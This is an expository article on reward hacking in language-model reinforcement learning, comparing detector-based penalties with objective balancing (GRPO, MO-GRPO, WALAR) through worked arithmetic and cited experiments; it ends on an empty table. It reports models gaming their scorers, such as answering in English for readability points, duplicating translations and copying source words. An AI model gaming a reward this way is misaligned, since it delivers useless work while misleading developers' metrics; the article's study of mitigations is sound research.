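# Penalising a known reward hack or balancing the objectives: how to prevent over-optimisation in language-model reinforcement learning

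## How a language model over-optimises its reward

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on scores instead of on examples to copy. The model receives a prompt and writes several answers. A scoring program gives each answer a number, the reward, and an optimiser changes the model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The cycle repeats over many thousands of prompts. Researchers call the model in this setting a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt.

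The model learns by comparing many answers to the same prompt. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the example of eight attempts at one maths problem. The model learns from these only if some are right and some are wrong, because it needs both successes to imitate and failures to move away from.

The source of the reward depends on the task. In mathematics it is often a checker that compares the final answer with the known one. For open-ended writing it is usually a reward model, a second neural network that has learned from people's choices between pairs of answers. It can also be a formula that counts words. Each of these rewards is a proxy for what the developer wants. For example, a developer may want a translation that a beginner in Japanese can follow, but have only a program that measures sentence length and vocabulary. Aouad,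 El Gadarri and Farias (2026) point out in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that reward models, too, learn from limited data and remain imperfect proxies for what users prefer.

### Reward hacking and over-optimisation

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward through behaviour that does not serve the intended goal, or harms it. The model can do this without breaking any rule. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the typical case as an agent "optimizing the objective exactly as specified" when the specification differs from what the designer intended. It distinguishes flaws in the reward from bugs in the agent's environment, and notes that a flawed reward should generally be fixed by changing what earns reward.

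The first formal definition came from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. In words, a measured reward is hackable with respect to the true reward if some change of policy raises the measured reward and lowers the true one. In symbols, let J(π) be the average measured reward of a policy π and T(π) its average true reward. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

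J(π) < J(π′) and T(π) > T(π′).

One example is a robot that cleans a house. The owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at one point each, but rewards the robot only for the attic. Cleaning only the attic earns a measured reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. Cleaning only the bedroom and kitchen earns a measured reward of 0 and a true reward of 2. A robot that switches from the second plan to the first raises its measured reward but halves its true reward.

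Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, a measured reward can be unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Almost any reward a developer can write down is therefore hackable, and remains so after an imperfect repair. But a reward counts as hackable if any harmful change of policy exists, whether or not training would find it. Skalse and colleagues themselves call their definitions conservative.

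Over-optimisation means training so far on an imperfect reward that the reward keeps rising while real quality falls. Many authors, including Aouad and colleagues, use the term interchangeably with "reward hacking". Distinguishing them is useful because reward hacking is something a model does, while over-optimisation is a stage that a training run reaches.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Human judgements are expensive, so they let a large "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters play the part of the human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and on these labels they trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised language models against the proxies and watched the gold score. It rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. For reinforcement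 learning the gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d (α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the distance between the trained model and its starting point (the distance is the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ), and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The curve peaks where log d = α/β − 1, and beyond that point every further step in training does harm.

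Searching harder for a high proxy score can make the result worse, because the highest-scoring answer out of a great many tends to be one that the proxy overrates. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the item most.

Improving the proxy helps, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues find that the achievable gain in true quality grows roughly as the square root of either the KL divergence that training allows or the logarithm of the number of human comparisons behind the reward model, whichever is smaller. Each tenfold increase in comparisons therefore allows only a fixed amount of extra safe optimisation. When the reward is a fixed formula, there are no comparisons to add.

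### How GRPO turns scores into updates

Much current work uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt the model writes a group of answers, 64 of them in that paper. Each answer then receives an advantage, which measures how much better or worse it scored than its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

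The standard deviation measures how spread out the rewards are. It is the square root of their average squared distance from the mean. A positive advantage makes each token (word or word fragment) of the answer more likely, and a negative advantage makes each token less likely.

Suppose four answers to a prompt earn rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The mean is 0.6. The squared differences from the mean are 0.09, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.09, which average 0.05, so the standard deviation is about 0.224.

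| Answer | Reward | Reward minus mean | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | +0.3 | +1.34 |
| B | 0.7 | +0.1 | +0.45 |
| C | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.45 |
| D | 0.3 | −0.3 | −1.34 |

If the four rewards had been 0.63, 0.61, 0.59 and 0.57, the advantages would be exactly the same, because the differences and the standard deviation would both be ten times smaller. GRPO therefore gives trivial reward differences within a group as much weight as large ones.

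Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, regard dividing by the standard deviation as a bias, because it gives extra weight to questions whose rewards hardly vary, which are those the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Their variant, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), drops the division and uses the third column of the table unchanged. It also removes a separate correction for the length of answers.

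Dropping the division also has a drawback. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) observes that it reduces the weight of hard questions on which only a few answers succeed, and those may be the most instructive ones. Bay and Yearick's formulas give the size of this effect when answers are marked only right or wrong. With one right answer in four, GRPO's update is 87 per cent as strong as it is with two in four, while Dr. GRPO's is 75 per cent as strong.

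GRPO's objective also contains a term that keeps the model near its starting point. It subtracts β times the KL divergence between the model in training and a frozen reference copy. The developer chooses the weight β (0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*), which is unrelated to the β in Gao's curve. A reward model is accurate only on text like the text it learned from, and the KL term discourages the policy from producing text where the scores mean little. Liu and colleagues leave the term out when a rule-based checker supplies the reward, because a checker does not lose accuracy in this way. Some developers drop it for practical reasons. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics problems, was trained without it because the reference copy did not fit into the memory of the two processors used.

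It is unclear how much the KL penalty protects against over-optimisation. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty slowed the model's drift from its starting point, but the gold score at any given amount of drift was the same with or without it. The penalty therefore had much the same effect as stopping training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

### Several objectives in one number

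So far each answer has had a single reward, but developers usually want several things at once, and no one scorer covers them all. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists efficiency, safety, coherence and freedom from gender bias among the qualities that users expect besides accuracy. A maths model may have to be correct and brief, and put its answer in a format that other software can read. Each separately scored reward is called an objective.

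The optimiser needs one number, so something has to combine them. The rule that does this is the aggregation, and Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, describe a weighted sum as the standard approach:

R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₙRₙ.

Here R₁ to Rₙ are the objectives and w₁ to wₙ are fixed weights for how much each one matters. GRPO then computes the advantage from R alone. The sum is simple and common, but other rules exist. *Aryabhata 2*, for example, multiplies accuracy by format, so that a zero on either gives zero.

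Adding the rewards together also loses information. With equal weights, an answer that scores 1 for correctness and 0 for brevity gets the same total as one that scores 0 and 1, so the optimiser treats a long correct answer the same as a short wrong one. This matters because one is usually easier to produce than the other. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) stress that the main objective, such as solving the problem, tends to be harder to satisfy than extras such as keeping the answer short. Raising the weight of the harder objective does not always help. In the *GDPO* experiments, the model often optimised the easier objective regardless of the weights.

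### The translation that came out in English

In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to translate English into "easily readable Japanese". The reward was an equally weighted sum of BLEURT, a learned measure of translation accuracy, and jReadability, a formula for how easily a learner can read a Japanese text. One of the models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, trained with GRPO, learned to answer in English. Given a sentence about technology and working from home, it returned a simpler English sentence about technology.

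This earned a high reward because of how the readability formula works. Hasebe and Lee (2015), in *Introducing a Readability Evaluation System for Japanese Language Education*, fitted it to textbooks for learners and transcripts from the Japanese parliament. The formula starts at 11.724 and only subtracts points, for sentence length, words of Chinese origin, native Japanese words, verbs and auxiliary verbs. Real Japanese always loses points for several of these. The easiest level on the scale runs from about 5.5 to 6.5. Ichihara and colleagues used the software package *jreadability*, and the sample text on its PyPI page, a greeting with a remark about the weather, scores 6.4. An English sentence of fourteen words contains no Chinese-origin or native Japanese vocabulary. If the software finds no Japanese verbs in it either, the formula deducts only 0.8 for length and returns 10.9, far above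 anything in a beginner's textbook. Hasebe and Lee built the formula to grade Japanese, so they had no need to make it recognise English.

Ichihara and colleagues evidently report a rescaled readability score, with values below 1. The English answer scored 0.99 for readability and 0.57 for accuracy, a total of 1.56. A proper Japanese translation of the same sentence, from a model trained differently, scored 0.40 and 0.69, a total of 1.09. The reward included accuracy, which favoured the Japanese answer by 0.12, but readability favoured the English one by 0.59. For this pair, accuracy would have needed about five times the weight of readability for the Japanese answer to score higher. Neither scorer checked whether the answer was in Japanese.

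In a group of one such English answer and three such Japanese ones, GRPO gives the English answer an advantage of +1.73 and each Japanese answer −0.58. Dr. GRPO gives smaller advantages with the same signs, +0.35 and −0.12. Either way, the next group will probably contain more English. Once all four answers are in English, the updates can only favour some English answers over others. The model drifted into English even though the KL term was on throughout, at the same weight of 0.04 as in *DeepSeekMath*.

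Researchers have proposed three remedies. The first is to subtract a large penalty from the reward whenever a detector, in this case a language-identification program, finds that an answer is not in the requested language. The second, which Ichihara and colleagues favour, is to balance the objectives by rescaling accuracy and readability so that both influence the update, without forbidding any answer. The third is to rank the objectives. Li and colleagues do this with a gate that gives an answer credit for a lesser objective only if it satisfies the main one.

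## The case for penalising the known failure

An English answer to a request for Japanese is useless, however easy it is to read. The argument for a penalty rests on cases like this, in which the failure is never acceptable, a program can detect it with little compute, and the developer has already seen it happen. If the reward doesn't account for a failure the developer knows about, the obvious remedy is to add a penalty for it.

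A weighted sum cannot rule out a behaviour entirely. Whatever the weights, a large enough gain in readability will make up for some loss of accuracy. Balancing the objectives changes how large that gain must be, but a scorer that is wrong by a wide enough margin can still outweigh the others. A large penalty for answering in the wrong language prevents high scores on other objectives from making up for it.

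The check also takes little effort. Language identification needs neither a reference translation nor a human judge, and one program, GlotLID, covers more than 1,600 languages. The developer can easily measure the check's effect by counting wrong-language answers before and after training.

Many failures are unacceptable only for certain prompts. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, found that image generators drifted towards photorealism during training even when the prompt asked for a cartoon. Because photorealism is right for some other prompts, they had a language model label every training prompt in advance with the failures that apply to it. Translation is simpler, since the prompt names the target language.

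### Three forms of penalty

Let R be the original reward, and let D be 1 if the detector finds the named failure in an answer and 0 if it does not. The simplest penalty subtracts a fixed amount P from every offending answer:

R′ = R − P·D.

A penalised response keeps the rest of its score, so P has to exceed whatever the failure gained. In the Japanese example, the English answer scored 1.56 and the proper translation 1.09, so any P below 0.47 would have left the English answer ahead. A developer rarely knows this margin in advance, and it can grow during training.

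*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how an answer can offset a deduction by gaining points elsewhere. It studies medical advice, using a reward that adds up points from a checklist. Before any training, the researchers edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, while naming an extra medical item without analysing it raised it by 7.3. They then grouped the criteria so that a group earned credit only if the answer met all of them, and gave each group a failure clause that cancels its credit. Under the new reward, the deletion lowered the score by 2.2 points and the extra item raised it by only 2.2.

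A floor discards the offender's score and puts a fixed low one, F, in its place:

R′ = F if D = 1, and R′ = R otherwise.

If every flagged answer gets the lowest possible score, nothing else in it can make up for the failure. The developer only needs to know what that score is, which is easier to find than the largest gain the failure might bring. The drawback is that all flagged answers score the same, so a translation with one stray English clause does no better than one entirely in English if the detector flags both.

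A gate gives credit only if the answer passes a check. In *CARE* (2026), a method that adds such checks automatically during training, the gate is a product:

R′ = R × s₁ × s₂ × … × sₖ,

where each s is 1 if the answer passes that check and 0 if it fails. One failed check brings the whole reward to zero. For rewards between 0 and 1 this amounts to a floor at zero, but it can backfire when rewards are negative. On a scale from −25 to 0, a wrong-language answer worth −20 would rise to 0, the best score available.

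A gate can also cover a single component of the reward. Ban and colleagues standardise their human-preference score so that an average image gets 0, and then apply a veto:

z′ = z − v·max(z, 0),

where z is the standardised score and v is 1 if a detector has flagged the image. A flagged image at +1.2 drops to 0, and one at −0.8 stays where it is. They chose this one-sided rule so that the model could not raise its reward merely by satisfying the detectors. One of their models, FLUX.2-dev, gained 69 points on a public leaderboard where users choose blind between two images. The recipe changed several other things as well, so the gain says little about the veto alone.

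The veto is weaker when an exploit is common and scores far above everything else, because the exploit then pulls up the average and leaves most clean images below zero. A flagged image at 0 still beats them on preference, so the rule is safest while the exploit is rare.

Strict gates can also leave the model with too little to learn from. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, trained a vision-language model to plan routes for a car. The benchmark's score falls to zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the drivable area, drives in the wrong direction or ignores a traffic light. Training directly on that score lowered it from 0.651 to 0.612 on real scenes and from 0.444 to 0.381 on synthetic ones. They attribute this to a single violation wiping out all information about the rest of the drive. Training with soft constraints, which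 subtract a penalty whose weight rises while violations exceed 1 per cent and falls once they are rarer, gave scores of 0.774 and 0.516.

This matters more the more often the gate closes. Before reinforcement learning, the car left the drivable area in about a fifth of the real scenes. A translation model that picks the wrong language in a few per cent of its answers is affected far less.

### What a penalty does inside GRPO

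GRPO subtracts the group mean from every reward, so adding the same constant to all of them changes nothing, as Bay and Yearick note in their proof. This has a consequence for subtracted penalties, because

R − P·D = R + P·(1 − D) − P,

and the last term is the same for every answer. Deducting P for the wrong language produces exactly the same advantages as awarding P for the right one. An additive penalty is therefore itself an objective, "answer in the right language", with weight P. Its detector is one more proxy, and an answer can collect the points by satisfying the detector while failing at the task. Only the size of the weight separates such a penalty from an ordinary objective.

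Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the size of the penalty matters in an almost all-or-nothing way. In the earlier group, the English answer had an advantage of +1.73 and each of the three Japanese answers had −0.58. A penalty of 0.3 lowers the English answer's reward to 1.26, which is still ahead, so the advantages don't change. A penalty of 0.5 lowers it to 1.06, just behind the Japanese answers, and the advantages flip to −1.73 and +0.58. A penalty of 10 gives the same advantages as 0.5. In real groups the Japanese answers' rewards differ from one another, which makes the change less abrupt.

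The general rule is easy to derive. Suppose a share p of the group offends, and the penalty is so large that differences among the other answers are negligible beside it. Offenders then score about −M and the rest about 0. The mean is −pM and the standard deviation is M√(p(1−p)), so an offender's advantage is

(−M + pM) / (M√(p(1−p))) = −√((1−p)/p).

The penalty M cancels, so its size does not affect the advantage. Each clean answer gets an advantage of +√(p/(1−p)), where p is the share of answers penalised. If one answer in eight is penalised, it gets −2.65 and each clean answer gets +0.38. If seven in eight are penalised, each of them gets only −0.38 and the one clean answer gets +2.65.

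*Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proves the same limit for a single extreme reward in a group, and also proves that the differences among the remaining answers shrink to zero as that reward grows more extreme. The paper is about corrupted rewards, but the same arithmetic applies to a deliberate penalty. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) reports a related pattern in training with right-or-wrong rewards. As failures become rare, each one gets a larger negative advantage while most answers get an advantage near zero, and the paper warns that such sparse corrections may be unstable.

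An oversized penalty therefore adds no deterrence, and it hides which of the good answers are better. Suppose a group has six good answers, scoring 0.60, 0.65 and so on up to 0.85, and two offenders. The table shows the advantages GRPO computes for different offender scores.

| Score given to the two offenders | Advantage of each offender | Advantage of worst good answer | Advantage of best good answer | Gap between best and worst |
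|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −1.73 | +0.55 | +0.60 | 0.05 |
| −1 | −1.72 | +0.41 | +0.74 | 0.33 |
| 0 | −1.69 | +0.17 | +0.95 | 0.78 |
| 0.55 | −1.24 | −0.77 | +1.59 | 2.36 |
| (six good answers alone) | none | −1.46 | +1.46 | 2.93 |

Lowering the offenders' score from −1 to −10 changes their advantage by less than 1 per cent but makes the gap in advantage among the good answers six times smaller, so training reinforces the worst good answer almost as strongly as the best. A score of 0.55, just below the worst good answer, keeps most of that gap and still gives the offenders a clearly negative advantage. The penalty that best preserves the gap is therefore one that barely ranks offenders last, although such a small margin risks letting some of them outscore good answers.

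This loss of contrast matters only if the good answers really differ in quality. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each reward as true quality plus noise, and points out that dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the noise when rewards are close together. In its experiments with a learned reward model, dropping the division improved both the quality and the variety of the answers. If most of the spread between 0.60 and 0.85 is noise, a penalty that shrinks it does little harm.

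An oversized penalty shrinks the differences between good answers under GRPO, but not under Dr. GRPO, the variant by Liu and colleagues that omits the division. With Dr. GRPO, the gap between the best and worst good answer stays at 0.25 whatever the penalty. But the offenders' advantage grows in magnitude with the penalty, from −1.29 when they score −1 to −8.04 when they score −10. The second figure is 64 times the size of the largest advantage in a group of the six good answers alone, so a few offenders could dominate a whole batch of updates. As a compromise, Li, Tian and colleagues propose smoothly compressing extreme rewards before normalising them.

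A penalty's effective weight can also differ from its nominal weight, the one the developer sets. Girgis and colleagues show that when GRPO normalises the sum of a reward and its penalties, each penalty's effective weight is its nominal weight times the penalty's spread, divided by the spread of the sum. They tested this in a small grid world where an agent had to reach a goal without stepping on lava or running down its battery. The target allowed violations in 1 per cent of cases, but even with small nominal weights, violations fell almost to zero early in training and stayed there.

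A penalty on something that varies by degree, such as length, needs more care than a penalty on something that is either present or absent. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) considers a penalty on long answers in a group where 15 of 16 are correct. Since advantages within a group sum to zero, some correct answers can get negative advantages just for being longer than average. The paper sets the strength of the penalty so that an answer with the top score and average length never gets a negative advantage.

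A penalty acts only in groups that contain both offenders and clean answers. If 5 per cent of answers offend, independently, then about 66 per cent of groups of eight contain no offender. The penalty has no effect in those groups, and the model still learns from the other rewards with their full contrast. If 95 per cent offend, about 66 per cent of groups contain only offenders. With a floor, all eight answers then score the same and the model learns nothing from the group. With a subtracted penalty, P cancels, and training goes on as if there were no penalty. A penalty added after the model has drifted is therefore much weaker than one present from the start.

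Reinforcement learning can also fail to teach behaviour that the model hardly ever produces. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) rewarded models only for writing one particular film quotation. Qwen2-7B, which wrote it about 3.5 per cent of the time before training, made no progress for about 40 steps and then learned the task, while Qwen3-1.7B, which started at about 0.5 per cent, never learned it. Likewise, penalising every other language will not teach a model to write in a language it never uses.

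### The first patches in machine translation

He, Wang and colleagues (2024) used this kind of penalty in *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback*, before GRPO became common. Their reward came from quality estimation, which scores a translation against its source text without a reference translation. The reward rose while the translations got worse. For one Chinese phrase about drinking whisky, the scorer gave a correct English translation 2.84. It gave 4.58 to a German translation, although the task was to translate into English, and 5.60 to an English version that added an invented list of tips for responsible drinking. Both kinds of error were uncommon early in training but could surge later.

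Their training method, RAFT, is simpler than GRPO. The model writes eight candidate translations and trains only on the one the scorer rates highest. The patched version, RAFT+, subtracts the penalty P from the score of any candidate that is in the wrong language or whose length is out of proportion to the source. He and colleagues made P infinite. This is harmless in RAFT because it rules out the penalised candidates without changing the order of the others. In GRPO, an infinite penalty would make the group mean infinite too.

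The clearest result came from the model NLLB-200-1.3B, trained on language pairs with little data. It scored 59.4 on BLEURT after ordinary supervised training. Unpatched RAFT lowered the score to 41.4, while RAFT+ raised it to 65.9. COMET, another learned metric, rose during the unpatched run, so it did not reflect the damage. Llama-2-7B, trained on the same language pairs with the same scorer, did well without the patch. Its two versions finished at 69.6 and 69.5, so the penalty did almost no harm where it was not needed.

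Professional translators then compared translations from Llama-2-7B after RAFT+ with those from the supervised model it started from. They judged the RAFT+ translation at least as good in 92.5 per cent of cases from English to Chinese and 87.3 per cent from Chinese to English. He and colleagues say that the method covers only errors that are easy to identify. It does not catch hallucinations, and language identification is unreliable for languages with very little written data.

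### WALAR

Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, extended the approach to GRPO and to many more languages. Their method, WALAR, is meant to improve translation for languages with few reference translations, so it too relies on quality estimation. The scorer is MetricX, a Google model that rates translations from −25 (worst) to 0 (best).

MetricX misses some serious errors. When a sentence about a doorbell company was supposed to be translated into Chinese, MetricX gave a Japanese translation −3.59 and an English paraphrase −0.66, which is close to a perfect score. A small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, learned to write its translation twice and did so in 100 per cent of its outputs, though larger models did not. MetricX can also accept a reference translation after the candidate, and it treated the second copy as that reference.

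The WALAR reward combines a floor with an extra objective:

r = −25 if the answer is not in the target language, and

r = MetricX + α × (word alignment) otherwise, with α = 20.

The word-alignment score pairs words in the source with words of similar meaning in the translation. Precision is the share of the translation's words that have a partner, and recall is the share of the source's words that have one. The score is their F1, a kind of average:

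F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Padding lowers precision, and omissions lower recall. If a ten-word sentence becomes a twenty-word translation with ten matched pairs, precision is 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67, so the answer loses 6.7 of the 20 available points because of the padding.

The floor of −25 equals the lowest score that a right-language answer can receive, but it is far below the score of a good one. A translation with a MetricX score of −5 and an alignment of 0.6 would get 7, which is 32 points higher. When a group contains a wrong-language answer, GRPO will therefore compress the differences among the good translations, as in the table above. But LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, the main model in the study, used the wrong language in only 7.67 per cent of answers before training. If those errors were independent, about half of all groups of eight would contain none,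 and more would if the errors cluster in particular languages.

Liu, Ouyang and colleagues trained three models on 250 sentences for each of 1,016 language directions (ordered pairs, such as English to Swahili). They tested the models on 1,414 directions, all into or out of seven languages. They also trained LLaMAX with parts of the reward missing. In the next table, spBLEU measures word overlap with a reference translation, and xCOMET* is a learned metric that gives wrong-language answers the lowest possible score. For both metrics, each cell lists the score for translation out of the seven languages, followed by the score for translation into them.

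| Reward used to train LLaMAX | Wrong language | Average length in tokens | spBLEU | xCOMET* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 7.67% | 83.0 | 15.73 / 18.81 | 65.73 / 69.46 |
| MetricX only | 92.43% | 40.0 | 1.47 / 3.27 | 0.01 / 0.13 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79.1 | 12.38 / 13.71 | 70.84 / 72.95 |
| Full WALAR | 4.44% | 65.2 | 18.11 / 20.87 | 70.25 / 72.43 |

Training with MetricX alone ruined the model. Adding the language check fixed the problem of wrong-language answers, leaving fewer than before training. But spBLEU still ended 3 to 5 points below the untrained model's score. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to over-translation, which means adding content that is not in the source. The trained model's translations averaged 79 tokens, compared with 62 for the reference translations. Length cannot be the whole explanation, because the untrained model's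 translations were slightly longer still and scored better.

The two metrics' results also conflict for this intermediate model, with xCOMET* rising while spBLEU fell. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues give more weight to spBLEU. It follows a fixed rule, whereas a learned metric such as xCOMET* may share the weaknesses of the learned scorer whose scores the training optimised.

Adding word alignment raised spBLEU by 5.7 and 7.2 points and cut the average length to 65 tokens. It also lowered xCOMET* by about half a point and increased the share of wrong-language answers by about half a percentage point. This second repair adds an ordinary weighted objective rather than a penalty in the strict sense, since it doesn't use a detector to forbid answers. WALAR's success is therefore evidence for combining a floor with an added objective.

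Word alignment gave copying a high score, because a source word copied unchanged into the translation matches itself perfectly. In preliminary experiments the models began to mix source-language words into their translations, and GlotLID alone could not reliably detect the mixture. The researchers added a second detector, MaskLID, which finds passages in another language and masks them, so that copied words no longer count towards the alignment score. They did not test the reward without MaskLID in the main ablation, so it is unclear how much copying MaskLID prevented.

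The weight α also needed tuning. On a validation set, raising it from 0 to 5 increased average spBLEU from 12.88 to 18.32, 80 per cent of the largest gain. spBLEU peaked at 19.71 with α = 20 and fell to 16.66 with α = 25, a drop the paper does not explain. xCOMET* was highest at α = 5, with 73.99, and fell to 72.53 at α = 20. Values from 5 to 20 work reasonably well, but choosing 20 depends on trusting spBLEU over the learned metrics, and spBLEU drops sharply just above it.

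Across all 1,414 directions, full WALAR raised LLaMAX's average spBLEU from 17.27 to 19.49. The average mark from Gemini 3 Flash, which judged the translations with access to the references, rose from 57 to 67 out of 100. The other two models improved less, by 0.5 and 1.0 points of spBLEU. Some of LLaMAX's gain was possible without reinforcement learning. When the researchers sampled 32 translations per sentence from LLaMAX, picked the best by the WALAR reward and fine-tuned the model on those, it reached 18.82 spBLEU.

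In a blind comparison, native speakers judged LLaMAX with and without WALAR training. From Azerbaijani to Portuguese, they preferred the WALAR-trained model in 42 per cent of cases, rated the two equal in 34 per cent and preferred the untrained model in 24 per cent. From English to Kannada, they preferred the WALAR-trained model in 51 per cent and rated the two equal in 39 per cent. These judgements support WALAR as a whole. People did not judge the version with only the language check, for which the metrics gave conflicting results.

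### Two readings of the same patches

This record can be read as evidence that patches work. The language check cut wrong-language answers from 92 per cent to 4, and word alignment brought translations close to the length of human ones. The faults also became milder. A translation in the wrong language is worthless, an overlong one is still usable, and one with a few copied words may be nearly right. On this view, a developer faces a short list of serious failures and can fix them one by one.

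Another reading is that each patch exposed the next fault. Once output in the wrong language no longer scored well, the model could still score well by adding content, and the term that discouraged this rewarded copying. By the end, the reward contained a quality model, a word aligner, two language detectors and a tuned weight, each with its own errors. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues also had to notice each failure before they could fix it.

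The readings differ over whether the next failure will be as easy to see as the last. Wrong-language answers are obvious. The overlong translations passed the language check and raised xCOMET*, but spBLEU showed the damage. However, spBLEU needs reference translations, and WALAR uses quality estimation because most of its languages have few of them.

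## The case for balancing the objectives

Ichihara and colleagues see the English answer as the result of an imbalance between the objectives. The accuracy scorer rightly preferred the Japanese translation, but readability had far more influence on training, despite the equal weights. If this imbalance caused the problem, the solution is to restore accuracy's influence.

Balancing doesn't require anyone to know in advance how the model will go wrong. In WALAR, the researchers could repair each failure only after they noticed it. Balancing uses the scores the developer already has, and it should weaken any failure that raises one score by lowering another. It also doesn't need a detector, which could be wrong.

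This only works if at least one objective registers the failure. When MetricX was the whole reward, there was nothing to balance it against.

### How variance decides which objective counts

Ichihara and colleagues measure an objective's influence by its correlation with the advantage. Correlation measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. An objective with a correlation near 1 almost alone determines which answers training reinforces, while one with a correlation near 0 has little effect.

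Suppose the reward is a plain sum of K objectives. Let σᵢ be the standard deviation of objective Rᵢ within a group and σ the standard deviation of the sum. For very large groups, the correlation of Rᵢ with the GRPO advantage A is

Corr(Rᵢ, A) = (σᵢ² + Xᵢ) / (σ σᵢ),

where Xᵢ adds up the covariances of Rᵢ with the other objectives. (A covariance is a correlation multiplied by both standard deviations.) The proof takes a few lines. The covariance of Rᵢ with the sum is its own variance plus Xᵢ, and dividing by the two standard deviations gives the result. If the objectives are uncorrelated, Xᵢ is zero and the formula becomes

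Corr(Rᵢ, A) = σᵢ / √(σ₁² + … + σ_K²).

If two uncorrelated objectives have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the denominator is √26, or about 5.10. The correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, even though the nominal weights are equal. They are the same under Dr. GRPO, because leaving out the division by σ only multiplies every advantage in the group by a constant.

The scorers in the Japanese experiment differ in a similar way. On news text from WMT, an annual machine-translation competition, the scores for translations by Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had a standard deviation of 0.064 for BLEURT and 0.205 for readability. If the two scores were uncorrelated with each other, the correlation with the advantage would be 0.30 for BLEURT and 0.95 for readability. This is only a rough guide, because the standard deviations measure spread across different sentences, while GRPO compares translations of the same sentence.

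### Standardising each objective before adding

The repair, called MO-GRPO (Multi-Objective GRPO), standardises each objective within the group and only then adds them up:

A = (R₁ − mean₁)/σ₁ + … + (R_K − mean_K)/σ_K.

Every term now has a standard deviation of 1. With K uncorrelated objectives, each has a correlation of 1/√K with the advantage, which is 0.71 for two objectives and 0.58 for three.

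The next table applies both methods to four answers. Scores are relative to the group mean, with a standard deviation of 1 for accuracy and 5 for readability.

| Answer | Accuracy | Readability | GRPO advantage | MO-GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and readable | +1 | +5 | +1.18 | +2 |
| Accurate only | +1 | −5 | −0.78 | 0 |
| Readable only | −1 | +5 | +0.78 | 0 |
| Neither | −1 | −5 | −1.18 | −2 |

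GRPO reinforces the readable but inaccurate answer and suppresses the accurate but hard-to-read one. MO-GRPO neither reinforces nor suppresses these two answers, and updates the model using only the answers where the two objectives agree.

Rescaling an objective has no effect on MO-GRPO. If a developer replaces Rᵢ with aRᵢ + b, where a is positive, the standard deviation and each reward's difference from the mean are both multiplied by a, which cancels. GRPO lacks this property, so WALAR's results depended on the choice of α. If MetricX and word alignment were separate objectives under MO-GRPO, every positive α would give the same advantages. But α could then no longer favour one objective over the other, and a weight that did so would have to multiply the standardised scores.

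Real objectives are usually correlated. For two objectives with correlation ρ, the general formula gives each an influence of √((1 + ρ)/2), so their influence is still equal. That influence shrinks as the objectives conflict more, to 0.50 at ρ = −0.5 and 0.22 at ρ = −0.9. In the Japanese experiment, the correlation was negative, but it stayed far from −1 and weakened during training.

With three or more objectives, standardising no longer guarantees equal influence. Suppose two of three objectives always rise and fall together and the third is independent. The first two each have a correlation of 0.89 with the advantage, and the third has 0.45. A developer who adds a second readability scorer much like the first therefore reduces the influence of accuracy, even if the weights stay the same. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a method that corrects for such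 correlations. However, the correction can give an objective a negative effective weight, and training then rewards the model for lowering that objective while the others stay the same.

### English to Japanese

Ichihara and colleagues trained three models of about 3 billion parameters: Sarashina, which specialises in Japanese, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. With Sarashina, GRPO raised readability while accuracy fell. MO-GRPO avoided this, and its BLEURT score came close to the 0.70 that GRPO reached with BLEURT as the only reward. Qwen gained less from MO-GRPO, which they suggest is probably because it does not specialise in Japanese. It showed reward hacking under GRPO but not under MO-GRPO. Llama, the model that had switched to English, did not do so under MO-GRPO.

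They also varied the group size with Sarashina and repeated the comparison on two larger models. Each cell gives BLEURT, then readability.

| Model and setting | Untrained | GRPO | MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
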